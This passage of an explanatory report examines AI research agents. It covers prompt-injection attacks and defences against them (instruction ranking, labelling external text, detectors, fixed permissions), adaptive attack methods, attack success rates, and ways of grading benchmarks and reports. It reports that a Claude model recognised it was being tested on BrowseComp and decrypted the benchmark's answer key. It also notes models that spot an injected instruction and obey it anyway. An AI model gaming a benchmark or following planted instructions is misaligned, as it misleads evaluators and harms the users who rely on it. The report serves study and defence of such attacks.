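| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Trained for the research only | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Trained for the research and privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% |
| The same, with all names removed from queries | 52.6% | 1.1% |

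Training the agent for research alone raised its web queries from 3.8 to 7.4 per task, which gave the observer more information. The agent trained for both sent 5.1 per task, but only 17% of its queries named the company, compared with 43% for the original model. It kept most of the gain in accuracy while revealing less.

The 6.5% figure may be too low, because the model that judged the leaks had also supplied the labels for the privacy training. When Claude Opus 4.7 judged 100 of the tasks, it found leaks in 52.0% of the original model's runs and 14.3% of the privacy-trained model's, which is still a large improvement. But the absolute rates depend heavily on the set-up, because the tasks encouraged leaks and the observer saw every query. The private files came from only three fictional companies, and the researchers trained no model larger than 7 billion parameters.

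A filter that checks one query at a time could miss this kind of leak, because each query may look harmless. The privacy training instead scored each new batch of queries together with earlier ones.

### What each defence assumes

The main defences work at different steps of an attack. Training the model and marking retrieved text are meant to stop the model from following a hidden instruction. Detectors are meant to catch the instruction before it does damage, and fixed permissions are meant to limit the damage if the model follows it.

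#### Training models to rank instructions by source

Developers can train a model on examples of conflicting instructions and reward it for obeying the operator and the user over text that a tool returns. This depends on the model recognising where an instruction came from and noticing when retrieved text contains instructions that would change its task.

According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, which are placed in external content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern for an earlier model. These figures measure the trained model as a whole, so they do not show how much of the resistance came from ranking instructions by source.

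The gap probably exists partly because an agent has to use some of the external content it finds. An email might legitimately contain a list of tasks, and a web page might tell readers to consult another page. An agent that resists simple attacks may also still be vulnerable to more elaborate ones. Radware's first attempts failed, whether they asked openly for private data or disguised the request as a legitimate one. The attack became reliable only after the researchers also steered the agent's use of its browsing tool and disguised the data it sent.

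#### Marking external text

An application can label all outside content and instruct the model not to follow any instructions in it. Microsoft uses a version of this called spotlighting, along with detectors and other controls, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. The method depends on the model recognizing the label and following the rule throughout a long session.

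The tests on real web pages give the idea some indirect support. Models obeyed hidden instructions less often when they could see a page's structure than when they received plain text. The lower rate for HTML is hard to interpret because about 20% of those runs ended in errors, mostly when the page was too long for the model. But snapshots had the same low rate with only 3.5% errors, so the structure itself probably helped. Deliberate labels might work better or worse than the accidental ones that page structure provides.

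Labels could also get lost in systems with several agents. If a searcher passes on only its summary of a labelled page, the orchestrator may treat a sentence from the page as the searcher's own finding.

#### Detectors

A detector checks text for signs of an injection and blocks it, removes it or warns the model. It relies on malicious text looking different from ordinary text. Well-designed safeguards of this kind can help a great deal. In Anthropic's browser tests of Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone, 7.6% with the company's older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 13.8%, 10.8% and 1.9%.

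OpenAI argues that detectors usually miss well-developed attacks that resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving away information or access. Recognising such an attack is about as hard as recognising a lie, and detectors often lack the context they need.

A model can recognise an injection and still follow it. In six of the 5,200 runs by Khodayari and colleagues, the model pointed out the malicious instruction and followed it anyway. In one of these runs, it switched to German as instructed.

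#### Fixing permitted actions in advance

The strongest protection against unwanted actions is ordinary software that fixes what the agent may do before it reads any untrusted text. This protection does not rely on the model's judgement. An agent asked to research a supplement might have permission to search and open pages, but not to send email. A hidden instruction to send an email would then fail even if the model tried to obey it.

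More flexible systems use information-flow control, in which software records where each piece of data came from and checks it against a policy before the agent acts. The policy might let the agent combine a private email with a web page in its answer to the user, but stop it from sending any of the email's contents to an outside address. Microsoft's FIDES uses information-flow control, and OpenAI uses a similar analysis to find places where untrusted content could influence a dangerous action.

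These methods assume that the operator can list the dangerous actions and that every action passes through the check. They can also hinder legitimate tasks when the right action depends on something the agent reads, such as the payment details on an invoice. OpenAI's two posts give no success rates for its controls.

### Why permissions cannot protect the direction of research

Fixed permissions work less well for the research itself. An operator can limit the agent's actions to search, fetch and stop, but the agent's queries still depend on the pages it has read. If software prevented untrusted text from influencing queries, the agent in the supplement example couldn't search for the trial named in the review article.

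A hidden instruction can misdirect the research without causing any forbidden action. It could tell the agent to search for a seller's own study, ignore a certain journal or stop early, all of which the agent has permission to do. It could skew the final report in the same way, since the agent has to base its conclusions on untrusted pages.

Lockdown Mode, a setting OpenAI released to many ChatGPT users in June 2026, restricts outgoing requests that could carry private data to an attacker. OpenAI warns that a prompt injection could still affect the behaviour or accuracy of a response (quoted in Willison, 2026).

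An operator can still reduce the risk to private data by separating the tasks, for example between two agents. One could research the web without seeing the user's files, and the other could combine the first agent's findings with those files without internet access. This would stop the second agent from leaking anything through a query, but it would not work well for questions like those in MosaicLeaks, where the agent needs a private fact to know what to search for.

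### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates safety

A test measures resistance only to the injection attacks it includes. AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, puts agents in simulated working environments and measures both whether they complete the user's task and whether they resist injections. Both measures are necessary because an agent that refused all external content would be safe but useless. WASP, another framework, tests injections against agents that use the web.

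If testers reuse a fixed list of attacks, developers can train their models and detectors on it, and scores will improve even if new attacks still work. Real attackers can also change their wording after a failure. In an adaptive test, the tester does the same, using the system's response to improve the next attempt.

Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Inject*, show that the choice of attack can greatly change how safe a model looks. They tested seven models in simulated email, GitHub and Slack environments. An established adaptive method succeeded in 32.8% of cases on average. Their own method, which spread the malicious instruction over several incomplete pieces of text, succeeded in 61.4% and did better on every model.

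The attacker in this study could run the target system repeatedly and observe which tools it used. An outsider attacking a commercial product would usually see less, so the 61.4% rate is closer to a stress-test result than an estimate of everyday risk.

Developers have begun to automate this kind of testing. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker trained by reinforcement learning to test the company's browser agent. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had saturated the common robustness tests, which could no longer reveal much difference between them. OpenAI therefore trained another model, GPT-Red, to find new weaknesses.

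### Recent results

Published attack success rates vary widely because they come from different tasks, attacks and numbers of attempts. Anthropic's system cards, which describe each model's abilities and risks, show how much these conditions matter. The table combines figures for two Claude models from 2026, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, as reported by VentureBeat.

| Model and setting | Attempts | Attack succeeded without safeguards | With safeguards |
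|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% | – |
| Opus 4.6, controlling a screen | 1 | 17.8% | – |
| Opus 4.6, controlling a screen | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 1 | 7.0% | 2.1% |

For Opus 4.8 in a browser, the rate was about 31% before safeguards. A low score in one setting therefore says little about another.

The number of attempts matters just as much. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

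1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, in which a single strong attack attempt succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% in ten attempts and over 99% in 100. The measured rates were lower, at 33.6% and 63%, probably because some attacks almost always fail and others succeed quickly. Even so, a low success rate for one attempt can become high over many attempts.

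Readers also need to know how a test counts successes. In Anthropic's browser tests of Opus 4.5, 1.4% of individual attacks succeeded. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment, so the share of environments in which at least one attack succeeded could be much higher.

Newer models have done better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites the model's July 2026 system card, which reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3%. It could be higher, because the sample was not random and attackers will look for cases that the test missed. In a more general Gray Swan test, attacks on Opus 5 had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

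Gray Swan later published its own comparison of models from several developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives attack success rates within 15 attempts of 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, with slightly higher rates for Anthropic's models. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model, had the highest rate, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it also supplies attack tools for Anthropic's tests, so its results and Anthropic's may miss the same weaknesses.

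The gap between models matters to anyone who builds a research agent from an open model, because they have to add safeguards that a commercial product might already include. But these tests mostly cover agents that write code, use a browser or control a screen. They do not measure how often a hidden instruction changes a research report's conclusion.

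## Benchmarks with short answers that can be checked

Developers mostly compare research agents on questions with one short answer. A program or an LLM judge can grade each response against a reference answer, so the hard part is writing questions that a capable agent can't answer from memory or with a single search.

### How to write a question that is hard to answer and easy to check

The question writer starts from the answer and works backwards. For example, the answer might be a hospital that ran a small trial of a blood pressure supplement. Naming the trial would make the question too easy, so the writer describes it with constraints instead. The question might then be, "Which hospital ran a supplement trial that enrolled between 100 and 150 people, whose lead author later held elected office, and whose results came out in the year the local football club was last relegated?"

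Many trials satisfy each constraint, but few satisfy all of them. If there are 20,000 other supplement trials, and one in ten has the right size, one in 50 the right kind of author and one in 40 the right year, the expected number that fit by chance is

20,000 × 1/10 × 1/50 × 1/40 = 1.

That is too many, since the question should have only one answer. A fourth constraint that one trial in 50 satisfies would reduce the number to 0.02. No search engine lists trials by their authors' later careers, so an agent may have to go through dozens of candidates, but someone who already has the answer can confirm it by opening a few pages.

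The question's writer can easily confirm that the chosen hospital fits, but can't easily rule out every other hospital. A benchmark may therefore mark a valid answer wrong. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) is a set of 335 questions about recent events. Several language models proposed rival answers to the questions, and people checked whether any of those answers also fitted. Three other people then tried each question, and the researchers dropped it if anyone solved it within 30 minutes.

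### From GAIA and BrowseComp to the benchmarks of 2026

GAIA, a 2023 benchmark for general assistants, is not entirely about searching, so Yu and colleagues used only its text questions to study search agents. OpenAI released BrowseComp in April 2025. Its 1,266 questions were written using the backwards method, and later benchmarks have reused or imitated them.

The table gives high scores from 2025 and 2026. The Claude results come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, and the GPT-5 results come from *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025). The other two come from LiveBrowseComp, which ran 11 models in the same search agent. All these models now have successors, so the table does not show which system leads today.

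| Benchmark | Questions | What the agent searches | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 1,266 | Live web | Claude Opus 4.6 with subagents, 86.6% (March 2026) |
| DeepSearchQA | 900 | Live web | Claude Opus 4.6 with subagents, 92.5% (February 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | Live web | Seed 2.0, 54.8% (May 2026) |
| LiveBrowseComp | 335 | Live web | GPT-5.4, 43.2% (May 2026) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 830 | 100,195 saved documents | GPT-5, 70.1% (August 2025) |

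DeepSearchQA requires complete lists as answers, so its score, F1, combines the share of listed items that are correct with the share of all correct items that the agent listed. Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge and was not written for search agents, though developers often run it with search switched on.

### Questions a model can answer from memory

A right answer does not prove that the agent found it by searching. LiveBrowseComp tested six models without any tools on questions from four older benchmarks, including BrowseComp and GAIA. They still answered between 20% and 62% of the questions correctly, depending on the model and the benchmark. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions correctly.

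These figures use pass@4, which counts a question as solved if any of four attempts is right, so they are higher than single-attempt accuracy would be. Some of the successes may be lucky guesses. But BrowseComp answers can rarely be guessed, so the models had probably learned many of them in training, or learned enough to narrow down the candidates.

Memory also affects how the agents search. In more than half of the queries that the researchers traced, the key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved page. Such an agent thinks of a candidate, then searches for confirmation. This can be a good way to research a question, but it works badly when the model has no candidate to start from.

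LiveBrowseComp is designed to create that situation. Each question depends on at least one obscure fact published in the 90 days before the researchers built the benchmark, such as a minor software flaw or a sports result. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the 11 models' average scores over four attempts ranged from 28% to 43%, compared with 51–77% on BrowseComp. The abstract gives the drop as 25–40 points, but in the detailed results it ranges from 14 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 36 for Seed 2.0.

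To test whether the new questions were harder or search engines had indexed the recent pages poorly, the researchers gave both sets to people who had not written any of the questions. These people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar times. This makes memory the most likely explanation for much of the drop. The advantage of recent questions doesn't last, however, because later models may learn the same facts in training.

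### What a right answer leaves out

Accuracy also doesn't measure how the agent reached its answer, and correct answers often come from flawed runs. It doesn't show whether the agent could write a reliable report, which requires selecting evidence fairly as well as finding correct answers. An agent could be excellent at identifying the hospital in the example and still write a report omitting the trials that found no effect.

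Accuracy also treats an admission of failure the same as a wrong answer. In another test, LiveBrowseComp had six models search a fixed collection after removing every document that supported the right answer. Their average pass@4 was 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without any search. The paper treats this as a weakness, on the grounds that a robust agent should keep a plausible answer when its search finds nothing. But an agent that declines to answer when it finds no evidence may be better for someone who has to rely on the result. The scores do not distinguish declining to answer from being misled by irrelevant documents.

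#### Calibration

A more useful agent would tell the user how likely its answer is to be right. Calibration is the match between an agent's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right. To measure it, a tester groups the answers by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

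Say an agent answers ten questions. It states 90% confidence in five answers, of which three are right, and 50% in the other five, of which two are right. Its calibration error is

5/10 × |60% − 90%| + 5/10 × |40% − 50%| = 20 percentage points.

Some benchmarks square the gaps before averaging them, which gives large gaps more weight. An agent can have a low error even if its confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to check. For example, an agent that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence has an error of zero.

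Chen and colleagues asked agents to state their confidence on BrowseComp-Plus. They ran each model with two search tools, one that matches keywords and a stronger one that matches by meaning. The results for six models were:

| Model | Accuracy, keyword search | Accuracy, stronger search | Calibration error, keyword search | Calibration error, stronger search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 13.5% | 9.1% |
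| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 12.6% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 22.0% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% | 29.8% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% | 33.0% | 29.3% | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 69.0% | 54.7% |

With the stronger tool, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 were about equally accurate, but GPT-4.1's calibration error was four times as large. GPT-4.1 was right 35% of the time, and its average stated confidence was about 90% if it was overconfident throughout and the error is a simple average. A user could learn something from Opus 4's stated confidence but would do better to ignore GPT-4.1's.

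Better search improved calibration for five of the six models, while o3 became more accurate but worse calibrated. All these agents had a search tool, so the results do not show how having one affects calibration. Measuring that would require comparing the same models on the same questions with and without search. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may be better calibrated.

### When the agent finds the answer online

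Many benchmarks are public, and people copy their questions and answers to other websites. An agent that searches the web during a test may find such a copy. This is a form of contamination, which means that test questions or answers appear in a model's training data or in pages it can find. Keeping the test out of the training data does not prevent contamination through web search.

Han, Mankikar and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured how often this happened to three of Perplexity's search agents (*Search-Time Data Contamination*, 2025). They looked for pages from Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets. The agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark with its answers for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, about 1% in SimpleQA (short factual questions) and 2–4% in GPQA (graduate-level science). In one run, the agent had worked out its own answer but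 gave the one from the dataset instead.

The agents did better on the contaminated questions from Humanity's Last Exam than on the rest, but those questions might have been easier anyway. Han and colleagues therefore reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the score on the whole exam would fall by 3.4% of 15, or about half a point. This is small, though they note that only 2.2 points separated two of OpenAI's models on the exam.

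Blocking one site leaves copies of the questions on others. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search. The scores may have dropped because the filter removed later copies and discussions of the questions, but it also removed legitimate new pages, and it relied on dates that some pages lack. In the same study, products differed in how often they retrieved Hugging Face pages, and agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never did.

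#### Medical benchmarks

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked beyond Hugging Face in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* and distinguished three kinds of leak. The search may return an address that points to a benchmark, or the agent may open a page with the question or its source text, or one with both the question and the answer. They tested Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch on six medical benchmarks, which exam-preparation sites and forums have copied widely.

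Tongyi opened a page with the answer for 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, an older benchmark, but for 3% or less in four of the other five. When it found an answer, it was right more than 95% of the time on most benchmarks. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions from MedQA, compared with under 3% for Tongyi. If the two counts used the same criteria, contamination depends heavily on the search tool, and one agent's rate is a poor predictor of another's.

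The paper's headline estimate, that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%, is less convincing. It appears to come from 149 medical questions in Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on the questions for which the search returned no benchmark-related web address. Those questions may differ in difficulty from the rest. The agent found the answer for only three of the 149, so copied answers could account for at most two percentage points of the gap. On MedQA and MedMCQA, scores were instead higher on the questions with no such address.

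#### A model that recognised the test

OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in an incident database, reports that in 2026 a Claude model detected that it was being tested, identified the test as BrowseComp and obtained the answers from the benchmark's encrypted answer key. The entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated, so it is weak evidence on details.

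On March 6, 2026, Anthropic reported that an improved check had found 11 more "unintended solutions" in the run with subagents. The company blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The model still answered eight correctly, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the best run with a single agent, the check found three more cases, which Anthropic marked wrong without another attempt, lowering the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Similar corrections lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score with subagents from 82.62% to 82.07%.

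The corrections don't show in how many cases the model recognised the test rather than finding a leaked answer by accident. Either way, the effect on the score was less than one point. The incident matters more for how testers protect their benchmarks. Encrypting the answers or blocking known addresses works against accidental discovery, but a capable agent that looks for the answers may find another way.

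For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked certain sites and had another Claude model check the records of all runs for signs of leaked answers. Staff reviewed the flagged runs and marked the answers wrong in confirmed cases. Outsiders can't repeat this check without the records, and Wang and colleagues recommend that developers publish them. They also recommend private questions and closed test environments.

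### The live web and frozen collections

A test on the live web measures an agent under realistic conditions, but nobody can repeat it exactly because pages change or disappear and search companies alter their rankings. If a new agent scores three points higher than last year's, it may be better or may have had better search results. *CAFE* (2026) gives this lack of control as the reason for testing on a fixed collection instead.

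BrowseComp-Plus replaces the web with 100,195 saved documents, which every agent searches with the same tool. To build it, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model each BrowseComp question with its answer and asked it to find pages that supported the answer. They dropped a question if o3 returned no usable evidence or if a program could not download every page. This left 1,005 of the 1,266 questions. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence and looking for more, and 830 questions passed. The researchers also added documents that looked relevant but did not contain the answer. On average, each question has about six supporting documents and 76 misleading ones.

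With a fixed collection of documents, a tester can change one component at a time. Switching to the stronger search tool raised GPT-5's accuracy by 14 points and Claude Opus 4's by almost 21. Comparing two complete products on the live web would not have separated the effect of the search tool from the effect of the model.

The tester also knows which relevant documents exist and can work out where an agent lost them. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, splits the loss into two factors:

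share of relevant documents cited = share that the search returned × share of those that the agent cited.

If 20 papers are relevant, the search returns ten of them and the agent cites eight of those, the share of relevant papers cited is 10/20 × 8/10 = 8/20. The search missed ten of the 12 uncited papers. Chaganti found this pattern in a small model that wrote cited summaries from a fixed set of 1,062 documents. Showing the model more of each paper raised the share of supported claims from 45% to 58%, but it still cited only about 40% of the relevant papers because the search had missed more than half of them.

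#### What a frozen collection loses

BrowseComp-Plus contains the 830 BrowseComp questions for which o3 or the students could find evidence on pages that a program could download, so the hardest questions are more likely to be missing. Each search returned only the first 512 tokens (roughly 400 words) of five documents. For 13.5% of the questions, the answer appeared only after that point in the documents that contained it. An agent could still answer these questions correctly by inference or from memory, but the limit lowers scores for a reason unrelated to the agent's skill.

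The collection is also far smaller and cleaner than the web. Its misleading documents came from ordinary Google searches, and nobody wrote them to deceive an agent, so a high score doesn't show that an agent can handle planted sources or hidden instructions unless a tester adds some to the collection.

Newer versions address part of this. *RIVO* (2026) adds 30,206 documents to the collection and has people confirm a path of evidence for every question it keeps. *CORE* (2026) tests agents on BrowseComp-Plus and two larger collections. The first has about 6.1 million Wikipedia articles and 232 questions. The second has 553 million web documents, which were not assembled for the benchmark, and uses only the BrowseComp-Plus questions that can be answered from those documents.

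Freezing the documents does not stop models from answering from memory. The six models in the LiveBrowseComp study answered 20–45% of BrowseComp-Plus questions without searching, again counting the best of four attempts. That share will probably grow as the benchmark ages. A live test with recent questions avoids this problem but is hard to repeat, so developers have good reason to report results from both kinds of test.

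### How to report repeated runs

An agent may answer a question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. Some papers report avg@4, the average accuracy over four runs, and others report pass@4, the share of questions answered correctly in at least one of four runs. An agent with a 30% chance of answering each question correctly in any one run would have an avg@4 of about 30% but a pass@4 of about 76% (1 − 0.7⁴). The average is the better guide for someone who uses the agent once. Pass@4 shows what the agent can sometimes do, which is useful only if the user can tell which of the four answers is right.

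Averaging more runs reduces the uncertainty from chance variation between runs, but not the uncertainty from the limited number of questions. With LiveBrowseComp's 335 questions, a score of 43% has a margin of error of up to about five points either way. GPT-5.4's lead of two or three points over Seed 2.0, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is therefore not good evidence that it searches better. On the full BrowseComp, a score of 84% has a margin of about two points.

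Comparing two agents question by question gives more information than comparing their totals. Suppose one agent gets 60 of 100 questions right and another gets 55. If the first answered everything the second did and five more, it is probably better. If the first answered 25 questions that the second missed, and the second answered 20 that the first missed, the same lead could easily be luck. Chaganti compared every pair of settings question by question on the same 63 tasks and calculated margins of error by resampling the tasks 10,000 times. Those margins don't cover variation between runs, since each setting ran only once.

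Reports of benchmark scores also need to include the settings, because they can matter as much as the model. Claude Opus 4.6 did considerably better on BrowseComp when Anthropic raised its limit from one million to ten million tokens per question. Anthropic also turned off the model's thinking mode for this test because the score was higher without it. Choosing settings by their score on the test tends to inflate the result, and a user with a smaller budget may get much weaker performance. For a test on the live web, readers also need the date, the search provider and the list of blocked sites.

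## How long reports are graded

Testers can grade a search agent by comparing its answer with the right one, but a long report has no single right version. If two experts were asked whether a supplement lowers blood pressure, one might arrange the trials by dose and the other by type of patient. Both reports could be accurate and useful without sharing a sentence. Each new trial also changes what a good report should contain.

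Testers therefore have to decide what they want from a report before scoring it. They can compare it with another report on the same question, grade it against a rubric (a list of weighted criteria), or check its claims one at a time. Most benchmarks combine these methods.

### Comparison with a reference report

*DeepResearch Bench* (2025), used in several studies described earlier, has 100 tasks across 22 fields. More than 100 experts helped create the tasks. The benchmark gives each report a quality score, called RACE, and a separate citation score, called FACT.

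RACE starts from the task, the report and a reference report on the same task. A language model first draws up weighted criteria for that task. They cover how complete and insightful the report is, how well it follows the instructions and how easy it is to read. An LLM judge then gives both reports points on each criterion, and the score is the tested report's share of the combined points:

quality score = report's points ÷ (report's points + reference's points).

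If the report earns 7 points and the reference 8, the score is 7/15, or 47%. A score of 50% means the report is as good as the reference, not that half of it is right. The reference gives the judge a fixed point of comparison, but if it is weak or out of date, a better report may lose points for differing from it.

*DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether outdated information lowers a report's RACE score. For each of 20 fast-changing questions, such as the legal status of TikTok in the United States, the researchers produced one report with current information from December 2025 and two that simulated what was known in January 2025 and January 2024. With the January 2025 information, the RACE score for completeness stayed at 50.0, and the score for insight fell only from 50.5 to 48.8. The researchers' own score, which uses a checklist that an agent compiles from a fresh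 web search, fell from 79.4 to 44.8, and to 22.3 with the January 2024 information.

The TikTok criteria explain the difference. RACE's criterion required the report to give the deadline for selling the US business, so an expired deadline could satisfy it. The new checklist required the current deadline, January 23, 2026. The researchers designed their checklist to catch outdated facts and chose questions on which such facts matter, so the gap would be smaller on most topics. But a buyer who needs current information can't rely on a RACE score to judge whether a system provides it.

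In another test, the researchers inserted circular arguments and unsupported claims into reports on ten questions while keeping the writing fluent. RACE scores fell by about 9% on average, and several flawed reports scored higher than the sound versions. A grader that checked the reasoning against outside sources scored the flawed reports about 40% lower.

### A rubric for each task

A rubric replaces the reference report with a list of things a report should or should not do. The grader decides whether the report meets each criterion and adds up the weights of those it meets.

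*DRACO* (2026) is a benchmark from Perplexity that ranks deep research systems, including Perplexity's own. Perplexity sampled 1,000 difficult English requests that users sent to its product in September and October 2025. It treated a request as difficult if the user had given a thumbs-down or reacted badly. A language model removed personal details and made the requests more specific, for example by adding the user's profession, a longer time span or more companies to compare. After further filtering, Perplexity kept 100 tasks in ten domains, including finance, law and medicine.

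Twenty-six experts developed the rubrics with help from a language model, and a second expert reviewed each one. A rubric went back for revision if Perplexity's system scored above 90% on the task, as it did on about 45% of tasks. The finished rubrics average 39 criteria per task. The table also gives the scores of the best system at release in February 2026, Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6.

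| Category | Criteria per task | Of these, penalties | Range of weights | Best system's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 20.5 | 0.4 | −500 to +20 | 67.9% |
| Breadth and depth of analysis | 8.6 | 1.1 | −100 to +10 | 66.0% |
| Presentation | 5.6 | 1.8 | −50 to +20 | 90.3% |
| Citation quality | 4.8 | 0.9 | −150 to +10 | 64.6% |

The largest penalties are for harmful medical content, from −50 for harmful guidance to −500 for dangerous recommendations. Penalties in other fields usually range from −10 to −25.

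#### How penalties change a ranking

If wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, the score for a task is

score = Σ wᵢ over the criteria met ÷ Σ wᵢ over the positive criteria,

with anything below 0 raised to 0 and anything above 1 lowered to 1. A report "meets" a negative criterion by making the mistake that it describes.

Suppose two systems write reports about the supplement. Report A is polished and covers a lot but contains a dangerous error. Report B is plainer and more accurate.

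| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the average fall in blood pressure correctly | +10 | met | met |
| Mentions the trials that found no change | +10 | – | met |
| Compares the results by dose | +8 | met | – |
| Explains who paid for the trials | +6 | met | – |
| Is well organised and easy to read | +6 | met | – |
| Claims the supplement can replace prescribed medicine | −20 | met | – |

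The positive weights add up to 40. Without the last criterion, report A scores 30/40, or 75%, and report B scores 20/40, or 50%. With the penalty, report A drops to (30 − 20)/40, or 25%, and falls below report B.

The order changes only if the penalty is larger than 10 points, so the ranking depends on how serious the rubric's writers consider the error. With a penalty of 50, report A's score would be zero. A second dangerous claim would then not lower the score further, because it cannot go below zero.

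DRACO also reports a pass rate, the unweighted share of criteria on which a report did the right thing. Report A passes four of the six and report B only three, so A would lead again despite its error. The effect was milder on the benchmark's medical tasks, where Perplexity's system had a pass rate of 79.2% with both Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but a weighted score of 73.6% with Opus 4.5 and 80.5% with Opus 4.6.

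#### What the percentages mean

Most factual accuracy criteria name a fact that the report should state correctly, so omitting the fact lowers the score as much as getting it wrong. A factual accuracy score of 67.9% therefore does not mean that 68% of the statements in the reports were true. The tasks average 0.4 factual penalties each, so at least 60% of them have none. A report that invents a figure no criterion covers will often lose no points, though it might under a general criterion against unsupported claims.

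The citation score also differs from citation precision. It mainly reflects whether the report cites primary documents, and the paper describes no step in which the judge opens the links. The absolute scores also depend on the judge. Perplexity's top system scored 70.5% overall with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge and 50.4% with GPT-5.2, but ranked first with both.

#### Perplexity's part in the result

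Perplexity selected the requests, organised the work on the rubrics and chose the main judge. Some of its choices worked against its own product, since it picked requests that the product had handled badly and revised rubrics on which its system did too well. Other choices may have helped the product, such as adding context to the requests, which the company did partly because it had found that its product succeeded more often when users supplied such context.

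The comparison was also uneven. OpenAI's two systems dated from June 2025, and Claude ran as an ordinary model with search and code tools because Anthropic did not offer its research mode to developers. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 59.8% that way and 70.5% inside Perplexity's system, so the extra software seems to have helped on these tasks. The published margins of 0.2 to 0.4 points cover only repeated grading of the reports, not how much the scores would change with a different set of 100 tasks. The tasks are public, so an outside group could rerun the test.

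#### Who writes the criteria

For *LiveResearchBench*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) had experts draft 100 tasks based on interviews and a survey of users. GPT-5 then turned each task into a checklist, which other experts corrected. One task is to find the size of the US market for business AI services, and an item on its checklist is whether the report gives the size for 2024 and 2025. As worded, that item only tests whether the figures are present, so a wrong figure could pass.

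*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025) instead applies the same 101 rubric items to every report. A fixed rubric makes it easier to see whether a system has the same weakness across subjects, but it cannot list the facts a particular report needs. Experts therefore wrote separate guidance for each of the 50 tasks, stating what an adequate report should cover. The judge receives both the rubric and the guidance, and scores each rubric item from 1 to 10.

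### Checking claim by claim

A rubric usually covers a few dozen things that its writers expected. To find errors they didn't expect, a grader has to check the report's claims. It extracts each claim, finds evidence and decides whether it supports the claim. The grader then reports the share of claims that are supported or the number of errors.

#### Against the cited page

DeepResearch Bench's FACT method judges each pair of a claim and its cited page, much as Onweller and colleagues did, and produces two numbers. If Sₜ is the number of supported pairs in the report on task t, and Uₜ is the number of all pairs, then

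citation accuracy = average of Sₜ ÷ Uₜ over all tasks

effective citations = Σ Sₜ ÷ number of tasks.

Citation accuracy is a form of citation precision in which every report counts equally, however many citations it has. If one report has one supported pair out of two and another has 90 out of 100, the average citation accuracy is 70%, although 89% of all the pairs are supported. The count of effective citations measures how much supported material a reader gets. Without it, a system could score well by citing sources for two safe facts and nothing else.

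FACT cannot detect a false claim that matches its source. Ben Avraham and colleagues showed this by taking 15 true claims with supporting citations and writing a false version of each, with its own supporting citation. The FACT score stayed the same as they replaced more of the true claims with false ones. This result follows from how they built the test, but source poisoning also pairs false claims with pages that support them.

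#### Against other evidence

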